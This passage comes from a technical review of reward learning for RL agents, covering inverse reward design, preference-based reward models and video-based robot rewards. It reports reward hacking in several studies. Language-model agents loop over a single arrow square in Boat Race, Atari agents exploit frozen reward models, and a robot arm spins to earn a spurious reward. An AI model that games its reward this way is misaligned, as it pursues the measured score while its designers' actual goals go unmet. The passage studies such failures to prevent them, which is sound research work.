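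Computing the distribution also takes a lot of computation. Z(w) covers every reward the designer could have written, and finding out what the robot would do under each one requires solving a planning problem. The researchers used two approximations. The first sums over a sample of proxies. The second treats the robot's training behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Both still involve explicit planning, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a car with a camera.

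Finally, the designers in these experiments were simulated, and their mistakes were random. Real designers may repeat the same mistake, such as always forgetting comfort, and the model has no term for that.

### Asking the designer

Caution hurts performance less if the robot can ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of questions that each have the designer choose the best of a few candidate rewards.

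In their example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her reward penalises price and stopovers, and the program correctly picks a 7-dollar non-stop flight. Because it never wrongly picks an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise those. Ordinary inverse reward design infers only that the 7-dollar flight is the best on offer, not how she feels about overnight flights.

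The program therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With one, it would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and with the other, an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice of the 8-dollar one shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her. The algorithm picks questions by how much their answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about the true reward.

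Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight choices and a 10-by-10 grid. After about five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than full inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions did better still. Questions about simple linear rewards were enough to recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, which eases the restriction to linear rewards. But the simulated answers came from the same model of the designer that the algorithm assumed, so real people's answers might be less informative.

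The method also interprets each answer through behaviour in the training environment. Alice's answers could reflect her view of overnight flights because her list included some. On a map without lava, two rewards that differ only in their lava weight lead to the same route, so her choice between them gives no information about that weight. The method therefore still depends on someone thinking to include lava in the training map.

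Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, made it easier to cover more environments. Normally a designer looks for one reward that works in every environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Here, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, then combines them with Bayes' rule by multiplying the probabilities of each written reward given the same true reward. For example, a map with grass but no lava provides information about grass, and a map with lava helps supply the missing weight for lava.

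Real people designed these rewards by adjusting sliders until a robot followed a path they had been shown. One study used grid maps, and another used a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and fragile objects. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with the best possible plan. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and it nearly disappeared when every environment contained most of them.

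### Watering plants without feedback

An agent may also visit places where nobody provides a reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied this with a simulated plant-watering robot. A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of states, actions and rewards. In a monitored one, a separate process determines whether the agent sees its reward, but unseen rewards still count towards its true return.

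The robot gets 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first test of generalisation, it received these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learned to predict them, and the robot trained on the predictions in both halves. It watered plants on the right about as well as on the left.

The robot's observations did not rule out a world in which plants on the right should stay dry, so a robot that planned for the worst conceivable reward would have left them alone. The network treated plants the same way in both halves, which was unproven but useful.

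The researchers then added cacti to the right half only, with a one-point penalty for watering one that the robot never saw. The robot watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though they looked different. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure such failures by dividing the reward model's mean squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 in the first test and more than 2 billion with the cacti. The second ratio was so large because the model predicted the visible rewards almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them did not reveal the failure.

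As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models give similar rewards where they have data and tend to differ elsewhere. Developers of language models also use such differences to penalise uncertain rewards. At each update, the algorithm draws ten models and improves the policy against the average of the worst five, or against the single worst.

In the final test, the robot saw rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also contained new kinds of plant. Three on-off channels encoded each type, with 110 for ordinary plants and 011 for cacti. The table gives waterings per run for the single reward model and the cautious policies' figures relative to that model's.

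| Type of plant | Single reward model | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rewards visible | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, rewards hidden | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, encoded as 100 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New, encoded as 111 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New, encoded as 010 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The single model led the robot to water the 100 type more often than ordinary plants on the left, though how often it did so varied widely between training runs. The code 100 is the opposite of the code for a cactus, so the network may have treated it as an especially good plant. The cautious policies watered the 100 type about four-fifths less without neglecting ordinary plants in the unmonitored half. This is more selective than avoiding everything new, but it relies on the 500 networks disagreeing in the right places. If they all extrapolated in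 the same wrong way, the worst of them would be no safer than the average.

### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on small grid tasks that Leike, Martic and colleagues had designed for earlier agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each task has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. The models received the grid as text and a list of possible actions, but no description of the goal.

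One task, Distributional Shift, moves the lava between training and testing. The observed reward is correct here, since it matches the hidden score. Without any training on the task, four models scored between −55 and −7 on average, where about 40 is possible. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but sometimes misjudged its own position, moving up into a lava square after reasoning that it was level with the gap in the lava. This failure differs from the one in Lavaland, and uncertainty about the reward would not prevent it. Practice prevented it in smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which learned the task well through reinforcement learning.

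Even with a correct reward, the models did not always learn to reach the goal. In Island Navigation, the agent loses a point for each step, and entering the water ends the episode. Most of the small models learned to head for the water, since drowning early lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one training run but not in others.

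Where the observed reward was wrong, training made the models better at exploiting it. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, much like the circling bicycle. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, out of a possible 50 or so. Before training, no model had shown this kind of gap.

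Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding varied outputs. None of these stopped the exploitation. The models found a rewarding habit so quickly that they never sampled a full lap, and feedback on individual steps can't reinforce a route that no run contains. In a separate test without training, telling the larger model Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A version of the same model that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without that instruction.

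Inverse reward design would not fix the reward in Boat Race either, because it assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training. It would therefore treat stepping back and forth over an arrow as evidence of what the designer wants.

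## Rewards learned from human comparisons and ranked demonstrations

Alice left lava out of her reward because she never thought of it, but she would have seen the problem at once in a video of her robot driving into lava. People can also recognise behaviour they can neither define nor demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned judgments of this kind into a reward for every step.

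The method runs three processes in parallel. The agent practises, using the current reward model to score its steps. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent and picks the better clip, calls a tie or skips the pair. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

### Step rewards from whole clips

The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of its predictions over clips A and B. The method assumes that the person prefers A with probability

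P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))]

This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win in a similar way. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

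Take the corridor robot again, and number the squares from 0 at the start to 10 at the desk. In clip A the robot is on squares 5, 6 and 7, and in clip B it is on squares 5, 4 and 5. Here are three rewards that the network might have learned:

| Reward | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 | Square 7 | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the desk | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
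| Bonus for square 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty for square 4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

A's sum is 0.4 higher in every row, so all three rewards give a 60% chance that the person prefers A. But they would train the robot to behave very differently. The first reward leads it to the desk, the second leads it to square 7, and the third is equally high everywhere except on square 4. Comparisons of clips from other parts of the corridor would help distinguish the three rewards. Neither clip in this comparison enters the side room, so any reward there fits the person's judgment equally well.

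If the person picks A, training raises the reward of every step in A and lowers that of every step in B, each in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Square 5 appears once in A and twice in B, so its reward falls overall, even though it is closer to the desk than square 4. The method relies on other comparisons to correct this.

Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the comparison between two equally long clips, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

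### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, they performed slightly better than agents that received that reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave positive scores to any behaviour that usually leads to success.

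They then used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari video games, with more mixed results. On the shooting game BeamRider and on Pong, even 3,300 comparisons from the program were enough to match or nearly match training on the game's score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never matched those trained on the score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom scores. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

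The one-legged robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the network had to generalise to the rest.

Asking people to judge single steps worked poorly, even though the aim was a reward for each step. On the robot tasks, getting the same results would have taken far more comparisons of single frames than of clips, and people needed a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip.

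### When the comparisons stop

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the reward model with the agent's later behaviour. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed it losing many points and winning few.

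Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this more directly on nine games. Their agents first imitated an expert's demonstrations, then trained on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons from the game's score. The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

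The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though it learned from a finished reward model and the first agent learned from an unfinished one. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the actual score collapsed.

This fits the return-gap formula, in which only errors in the states the new agent visits matter. The comparisons came from states that earlier agents visited, and once the model was frozen, no one corrected its overestimates in other states.

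New comparisons change the training data as well as the model. In the earlier two-state example, rare states made up 0.1% of the data but half of the policy's steps, for a coverage ratio of 500. If people then label clips of the current policy until these make up a tenth of the data, the share of rare states rises to about 5% and the coverage ratio falls to about 10. If the model still overestimated the reward in rare states by 5, its mean training error would be about 0.25 instead of 0.005, so refitting the model would reduce the error. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues strengthened this effect by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons.

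As with DAgger, the agent has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, even while people were still giving feedback. They found persistent reward hacking only after the feedback stopped.

Choosing which clips people should compare is also hard. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from this method and chose clips at random.

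They traced some of the hacking to the timing of the rewards. Their models generally matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, because a comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip earned the points. If a model gives its reward just before the character picks up a key, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away, much as the simulated bicycle collected its bonus by circling.

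New comparisons can't correct a judge's mistaken idea of the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The judges also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. These mistakes did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

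### Extrapolating beyond poor demonstrations

A frozen reward model can still work in states that nobody has judged. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from a few recordings of poor play ranked from worst to best.

T-REX used 12 recordings of partly trained agents for each of eight Atari games. Ranking them amounts to 66 pairwise comparisons (12 × 11 / 2). T-REX cut about 6,000 pairs of clips from the recordings for most games and treated the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. It fitted a reward model with the same logistic formula, then trained a new agent on that model without further feedback.

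The table shows scores from the best of three training runs. The last column describes how well the predicted reward tracked the game's score in play better than any demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Predicted reward tracked the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Well |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Well |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Well |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Well |
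| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Well |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Less well |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Less well |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less well |

The T-REX agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but in some of them that demonstration was weak. In Beam Rider, T-REX scored 3,336 points, while the expert recorded by Ibarz and colleagues averaged about 16,000. In Breakout, however, the same expert averaged only 38 points.

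Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking at 1, 2 and 3 km/h, ranked from worst to best. A robot that copies the best one will walk at 3 km/h. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking and gives 6 km/h an even higher score, so training on it pushes the robot to walk faster than in any demonstration.

But a reward that peaks at 3 km/h fits the ranking equally well. Which of the two the network learns depends on its design and its data, and which is right depends on the task. Brown and colleagues attribute their results partly to the large number of ranked pairs, which makes it harder for the network to overfit. They also credit the variety of the recordings, since poor runs show what not to do in many different states. In addition, they never paired a clip from a better run with a later clip from a worse one. This made the model more likely to predict higher rewards as a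 game advanced, which suits games where progress is visible on the screen. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left, although no demonstration had cleared them all.

The extrapolation was worse where progress is less simple. The Pong reward favoured longer games without a clear winner, similar to the endless rallies in the earlier experiment. In Hero, a maze game with several goals, the agent failed to score at all. I think the huge score in Q*bert was partly luck. The agent was following a reward that tracked the score poorly, but it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. On a simulated four-legged robot, T-REX covered a distance of only 7.3, while the best demonstration had covered 54.6.

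T-REX was fairly robust to mistakes in the ranking. When crowd workers compared the recordings, they picked the better one in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Agents trained on their judgments still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

Reward models are usually tested on how often they predict the preferred clip in pairs they haven't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a model can do very well on this test and still produce a useless policy, a failure they call reward misidentification.

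The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. For each task, a program with access to the true reward compared every possible pair of 324 recorded runs, making 52,326 comparisons. The runs came from a trained policy with different amounts of random action mixed in.

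| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm found policies that scored highly under the learned rewards, so it did not cause the failures. In Reacher, the bad policy's average return under the learned reward was 45.0, compared with only 3.4 for the good policy. The bad policy also scored higher in the other two tasks.

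In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further back also brings it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to favor moving the spoon further back instead of closer to the mouth. The same kind of extrapolation helped T-REX, but here the reward should have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth.

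In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Runs with high rewards also happened to have slightly faster joints, so the model gave joint speed a small positive weight. This weight barely affected the score of an ordinary run, but a spinning arm moved so fast that it earned a large reward. The spinning took the arm into states absent from the training data.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to find out what makes misidentification worse:

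- Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, where the model had misused an input that does matter.
- Errors in the comparisons led to much worse policies while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons trained worse policies than models with 98.5%.
- In one version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either.
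- Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and limited force. The model failed to learn this combination from the raw measurements, even with more data, a larger network and error-free comparisons. An added input that recorded whether the robot had scratched made a large difference.

A larger network didn't reliably help, and one comparison suggests why. The researchers measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, where 0 means that the two are equivalent. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 compared with 0.233) but further away on the states that policies reached in training (0.707 compared with 0.598), so choosing the network that fit the training data better would have meant choosing the worse one.

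They also tried to keep the policy near familiar states by training a second network to distinguish the reward model's training data from the policy's behaviour, then subtracting a penalty from the reward when behaviour looked unfamiliar. The results got worse because the agent found ways to exploit this network too. The network was fixed while the agent trained, so it had the same weakness as a frozen reward model.

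Collecting new comparisons did not solve the problem. Over 50 rounds, the researchers sampled ten runs from the latest policy, added comparisons that included them and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Accuracy remained high, but the policies were still poor. This is evidence against relying on new comparisons alone, although they helped in the Atari study. It isn't clear why the results differed, because the two studies used different tasks, and one compared short clips while the other compared whole runs.

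Tien and colleagues' results on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, are easier to reconcile with those of T-REX, which had outperformed its demonstrations on that task. They found that the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once the model had 7,140 comparisons. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input. Extrapolation is much safer when the reward depends on a single measurement and always increases with it.

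### Comparisons without a person

The logistic formula is still in use, but people now make fewer of the comparisons. In *SPEAR* (2026), a method for robot arms, a vision-language model (one that processes both images and text) compares the clips. Because such a model can't reliably tell similar clips apart, *SPEAR* predicts which pairs it can compare and submits only those. The agent starts with a temporary reward from the vision-language model, so that its early behaviour is varied enough to compare.

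*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, less accurate model for most comparisons and refers the uncertain ones to a more reliable judge. This matched or beat earlier methods with up to 80% fewer questions to that judge. *PrefO2O* (2026) transfers a reward model from earlier tasks and uses it to generate comparisons for the new task, which avoids collecting new labels each time.

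Using an automatic judge to compare behaviors makes it easier to keep updating the reward model as the agent changes. But the judge is also a learned model, and it may be least reliable in the strange states that a badly trained agent reaches. If it makes the same mistake every time, collecting more comparisons from it won't help.

Other methods learn only part of the reward from comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction that is added to it. A reward that leads to very bad behaviour may need correcting at only a few steps, and the method steers exploration towards them. For the corridor robot, this would mean keeping straight-line distance as the reward and learning a correction for the side room. *CoRe* (2026) has a similar structure, but a vision-language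 model helps design the main reward and judges the videos from which the correction is learned.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) address misidentification by asking for a reason with each choice, such as "avoids collisions". Training then emphasises the features of a clip that relate to the reason and plays down the rest. When conditions changed, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods, and on new tasks the policies performed up to twice as well. This should help most with mistakes like the spinning arm, where the model rewarded something irrelevant. A reason might not have corrected the feeding robot's reward, because the spoon's position was relevant and the model only got the direction of movement wrong.

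*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each step in a clip by its closeness to an expert's recordings, instead of counting all steps equally. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the step's distance from the nearest step in the recordings and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. With τ at 1, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The drawback is that a comparison has the least influence on the reward of steps far from anything the expert did, where a reward can add the most to imitation.

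If the agent can't collect new experience, the comparisons have to cover what the final policy will do. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how much data their cautious method needs, but the proof assumes a limit on a coverage ratio for whole runs. *GIFT* (2026) tries to adapt learned rewards to new conditions but warns that these rewards may give "arbitrary or misleading values" in states outside the training data.

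The largest change is in the amount and variety of data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For successful recordings, the model learns to predict how far the task has progressed by each frame. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to measure, but the attempt can easily be ranked below a success. The researchers therefore generated comparisons automatically, pairing successes with failures, recordings of the right task with those of another task, and normal videos with partly reversed ones.

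They tested the model on recordings from scenes that weren't in its training data. Ranking accuracy is a coefficient that is 1 when the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly, and about 0 when it does no better than chance.

| Training | Match with progress in successful videos | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
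| Progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A test on successful videos alone would have shown almost no difference between the three models. The comparisons made a difference on failed attempts, which a robot produces in large numbers while it is learning.

Liang and colleagues then used the model, without further training, to improve a real robot arm's existing policy. Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, a competing model that predicts progress on a five-point scale, success reached only 55%, because RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Liang and colleagues had included comparisons between different tasks to prevent this kind of error, so here broad training data partly took the place of the fresh human comparisons used in the Atari experiments.

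## Robot rewards learned from video

Unusually, Robometer's training data included many failed attempts. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, the large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. People make these recordings for robots to copy, so they have little reason to include failures, such as a robot dropping a cup.

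A video of a successful attempt is easy to turn into a dense reward. If a robot takes 100 frames to put a cup on a shelf, frame 60 gets a label of 0.6, and a neural network learns to predict such labels from the images. Another robot practising the task then receives the network's prediction as its reward at every step. The labels are accurate only if later frames are closer to success, which is true as long as nothing goes wrong.

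Suppose the second robot drops the cup halfway and moves its empty gripper up to the shelf. No video shows this, so the network has to extrapolate. The arm and the shelf look much as they do near the end of a successful video, and the missing cup changes only a small part of the image, so the network's output may well be close to 1. Robots often drop things early in training, so errors like this can seriously disrupt learning.

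### Similarity to a goal

VIP (2022) and LIV (2023) reward a robot for how closely its camera image resembles the goal. VIP uses videos of people to train a network φ that converts an image into a list of numbers. The reward for an image o, given a picture g of the finished task, is then

reward = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where the bars stand for the distance between the two lists. LIV also learns to match images with language, so the goal can be a sentence.

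Resemblance is a poor guide when a task has several steps. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that this kind of distance can show lost progress when a robot has to retreat, for example to get a better grip.

In *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) estimated how much future reward an agent could get from each state. Their data contained states and rewards but no actions, as in a video of someone else at work. They trained a model to predict each next state from the current one and one of a few invented action labels, then gave each recorded step the label that predicted it best. Ordinary Q-learning on the labelled steps produced a value V(s) for each state. An agent learning the task received V(s′) − V(s) as a bonus for moving from s to s′.

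These values are accurate only for the kinds of state in the recordings. Elsewhere they can be spuriously high, and the agent may seek those states out. When the researchers left the values unconstrained in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to open a microwave, every method did badly. They tried two remedies, and with either one the agents learned the task consistently:

- A simple statistical model of the recorded gripper positions estimated how likely each new position was. If the probability was below 1%, the state's value became 0.
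- The value network had the form V(s) = 1 − ‖φ(s)‖, which is high only when all the numbers in φ(s) are close to zero. Training produces such numbers for good states, but an unfamiliar state is likely to produce arbitrary ones. With 16 numbers of about 0.5 each, the length is 2 and the value is −1.

This bonus left out the discount factor, as the humanoid's did, so a falsely high value could still change which policy was best. The kitchen test used 24 measurements per state instead of images. The first remedy depended only on the gripper's position, so a door at an unfamiliar angle would not have triggered it.

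### Stages and progress

*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in STDR, a method that learns a reward from expert videos in four steps.

First, the vision-language model Qwen3 uses a description of the task and frames from each video to divide the video into stages, such as approaching, grasping and moving an object. This happens only once, before the robot starts to practise.

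Second, a stage network learns to infer the current stage from the last few frames. The K stages are numbered k = 0 to K − 1.

Third, a progress network learns to predict the fraction p of the stage that is complete. Its labels are again based on elapsed time, but within one stage instead of the whole video. Extra terms in the training objective penalise the network for scoring a later frame below an earlier one.

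Fourth, the two predictions are combined:

reward = k/K + p/K

A robot halfway through the third of four stages gets 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The reward is 1 when the task succeeds. Each stage adds at most 1/K, so an error in p can change the reward by no more than that. However, STDR uses this score directly as the reward at every step, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply.

STDR teaches its progress network to recognize lost progress using a technique from ReWiND, a 2025 reward model. It plays part of a successful video backwards and trains the network to lower the score as the video plays. The network therefore sees examples of a gripper moving away from a cup or putting it back down. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that reversed video is a limited substitute for real failures, because a real setback unfolds forwards in time. For example, a reversed video of a robot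 lifting a cup shows the gripper lowering the cup gently, not dropping it.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

STDR also has two detectors that lower the reward when the camera images look unfamiliar.

The first is a network that compresses the recent images and tries to reconstruct them. It learns mainly from expert videos, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the images are unlike anything an expert saw. If the error exceeds a threshold, STDR resets the stage to 0. In the example with four stages, this removes the 0.5 the robot was getting for reaching the third stage.

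The second detector measures the distance d between the progress network's internal features for the current images and its features for the expert's. As d grows, STDR relies less on the network's prediction and more on the progress label of the most similar expert images:

p = g × prediction + (1 − g) × label of the nearest match, with g = 1/(1 + e^(κd))

The constant κ sets how quickly g falls. If κ and d are both 1, g is about 0.27, so a prediction of 0.9 and a nearest label of 0.4 give a progress value of about 0.53. Under this formula g is never more than 0.5, so the nearest match has at least half the weight even in familiar states. Above a second threshold, the progress reward drops to zero.

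Low rewards for unfamiliar images keep the robot from exploiting some wrong guesses. But like the Lavaland robot's caution, they also discourage good solutions that no expert demonstrated. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STDR is less suitable for tasks whose stages can come in different orders.

A third safeguard applies to tasks that involve grasping. STDR can advance beyond the grasping stage only if a small network, using the images, classifies the grip as secure. When the researchers removed this check in two tasks, the stage advanced too early, and the robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

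### What STDR taught

The researchers tested STDR on 14 simulated tasks, with 30 expert demonstrations for each. Policies trained on its reward did better than those trained on VIP's or LIV's in all 14. For the three tasks from ManiSkill, a simulator that demands precise control, they published these success rates:

| Training method | PullCube | PushCube | PickCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 96% | 94% | 63% |
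| Handwritten dense reward | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Cloning the same demonstrations | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| LIV | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| VIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 0% | 0% | 1% |

STDR's large lead over cloning shows how much more a robot can get out of 30 demonstrations if it can also practise. It does not show that STDR needs less experience overall, since the cloned policy had no practice. On PickCube, STDR was well behind the handwritten reward, which used exact measurements from the simulator while STDR used only images.

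The researchers removed the stage network, the progress network and the grasp check in separate tests, but they never removed either detector of unfamiliar images, so it is unclear how much the detectors helped. Learning was slower and less consistent without the progress network, and the final success rate was lower without the stage network.

The test with a real robot arm was also limited. For each task, STDR learned from 10 successful videos and then scored five new successful videos and several failures. Its reward rose steadily in the successful videos and stayed low in the failures, while VIP and LIV kept giving positive rewards after the robot had dropped an object. The researchers did not train a policy on the real robot, so the videos contained no behavior learned by exploiting the reward.

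### Withholding uncertain rewards

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without a detector. Their reward model learns from ordinary videos to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same moment of an activity. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration. It compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration, and the position of the best match gives the robot's progress. The robot gets 1 point if the match is good enough and its progress exceeds its previous best. Otherwise it gets nothing and its progress stays the same.

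This treats unfamiliar states more mildly than STDR does. A robot that drops the cup keeps the points it has, but must get further than before to earn more. The drawback is that the reward doesn't signal that dropping the cup was a mistake.

The researchers compared the total reward that several models gave to one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth, applying the same rule about new bests to each model. The failed attempt got 50% as much as the successful one with RARM, 82% with VIP and 88% with Robometer. When they removed the check on the quality of the match, the failed attempt got 189% as much. This is only one pair of attempts, but removing the check also made learning worse in both simulated tasks where they tried it. Making the check too strict also made learning worse, because it blocked real progress.

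The experiments also included training a real two-armed robot. The table shows its successes out of 30 attempts, before training and after 90 practice runs with each reward.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
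| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding, where the robot rarely succeeded by chance. In the passing task, Robometer did much worse than a plain success signal, so a dense reward with large errors can be worse than a sparse one.

In simulation, RARM also gave the robot some ability to recover. Pushing the arm 10 centimetres off course in the middle of a task reduced success from 96% to 79%. A 20-centimetre push reduced it to 48%, still about twice the rate with Robometer.

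### Learning from past successes and failures

A robot can also build a dense reward from its own attempts, many of which fail. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) rewards each step according to whether it is more typical of past successes or past failures.

Let w⁺ be the share of successful runs in which the robot took a particular action in a particular state at a particular step, and let w⁻ be the same share for failed runs. The reward is

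task reward + λ log(w⁺/w⁻)

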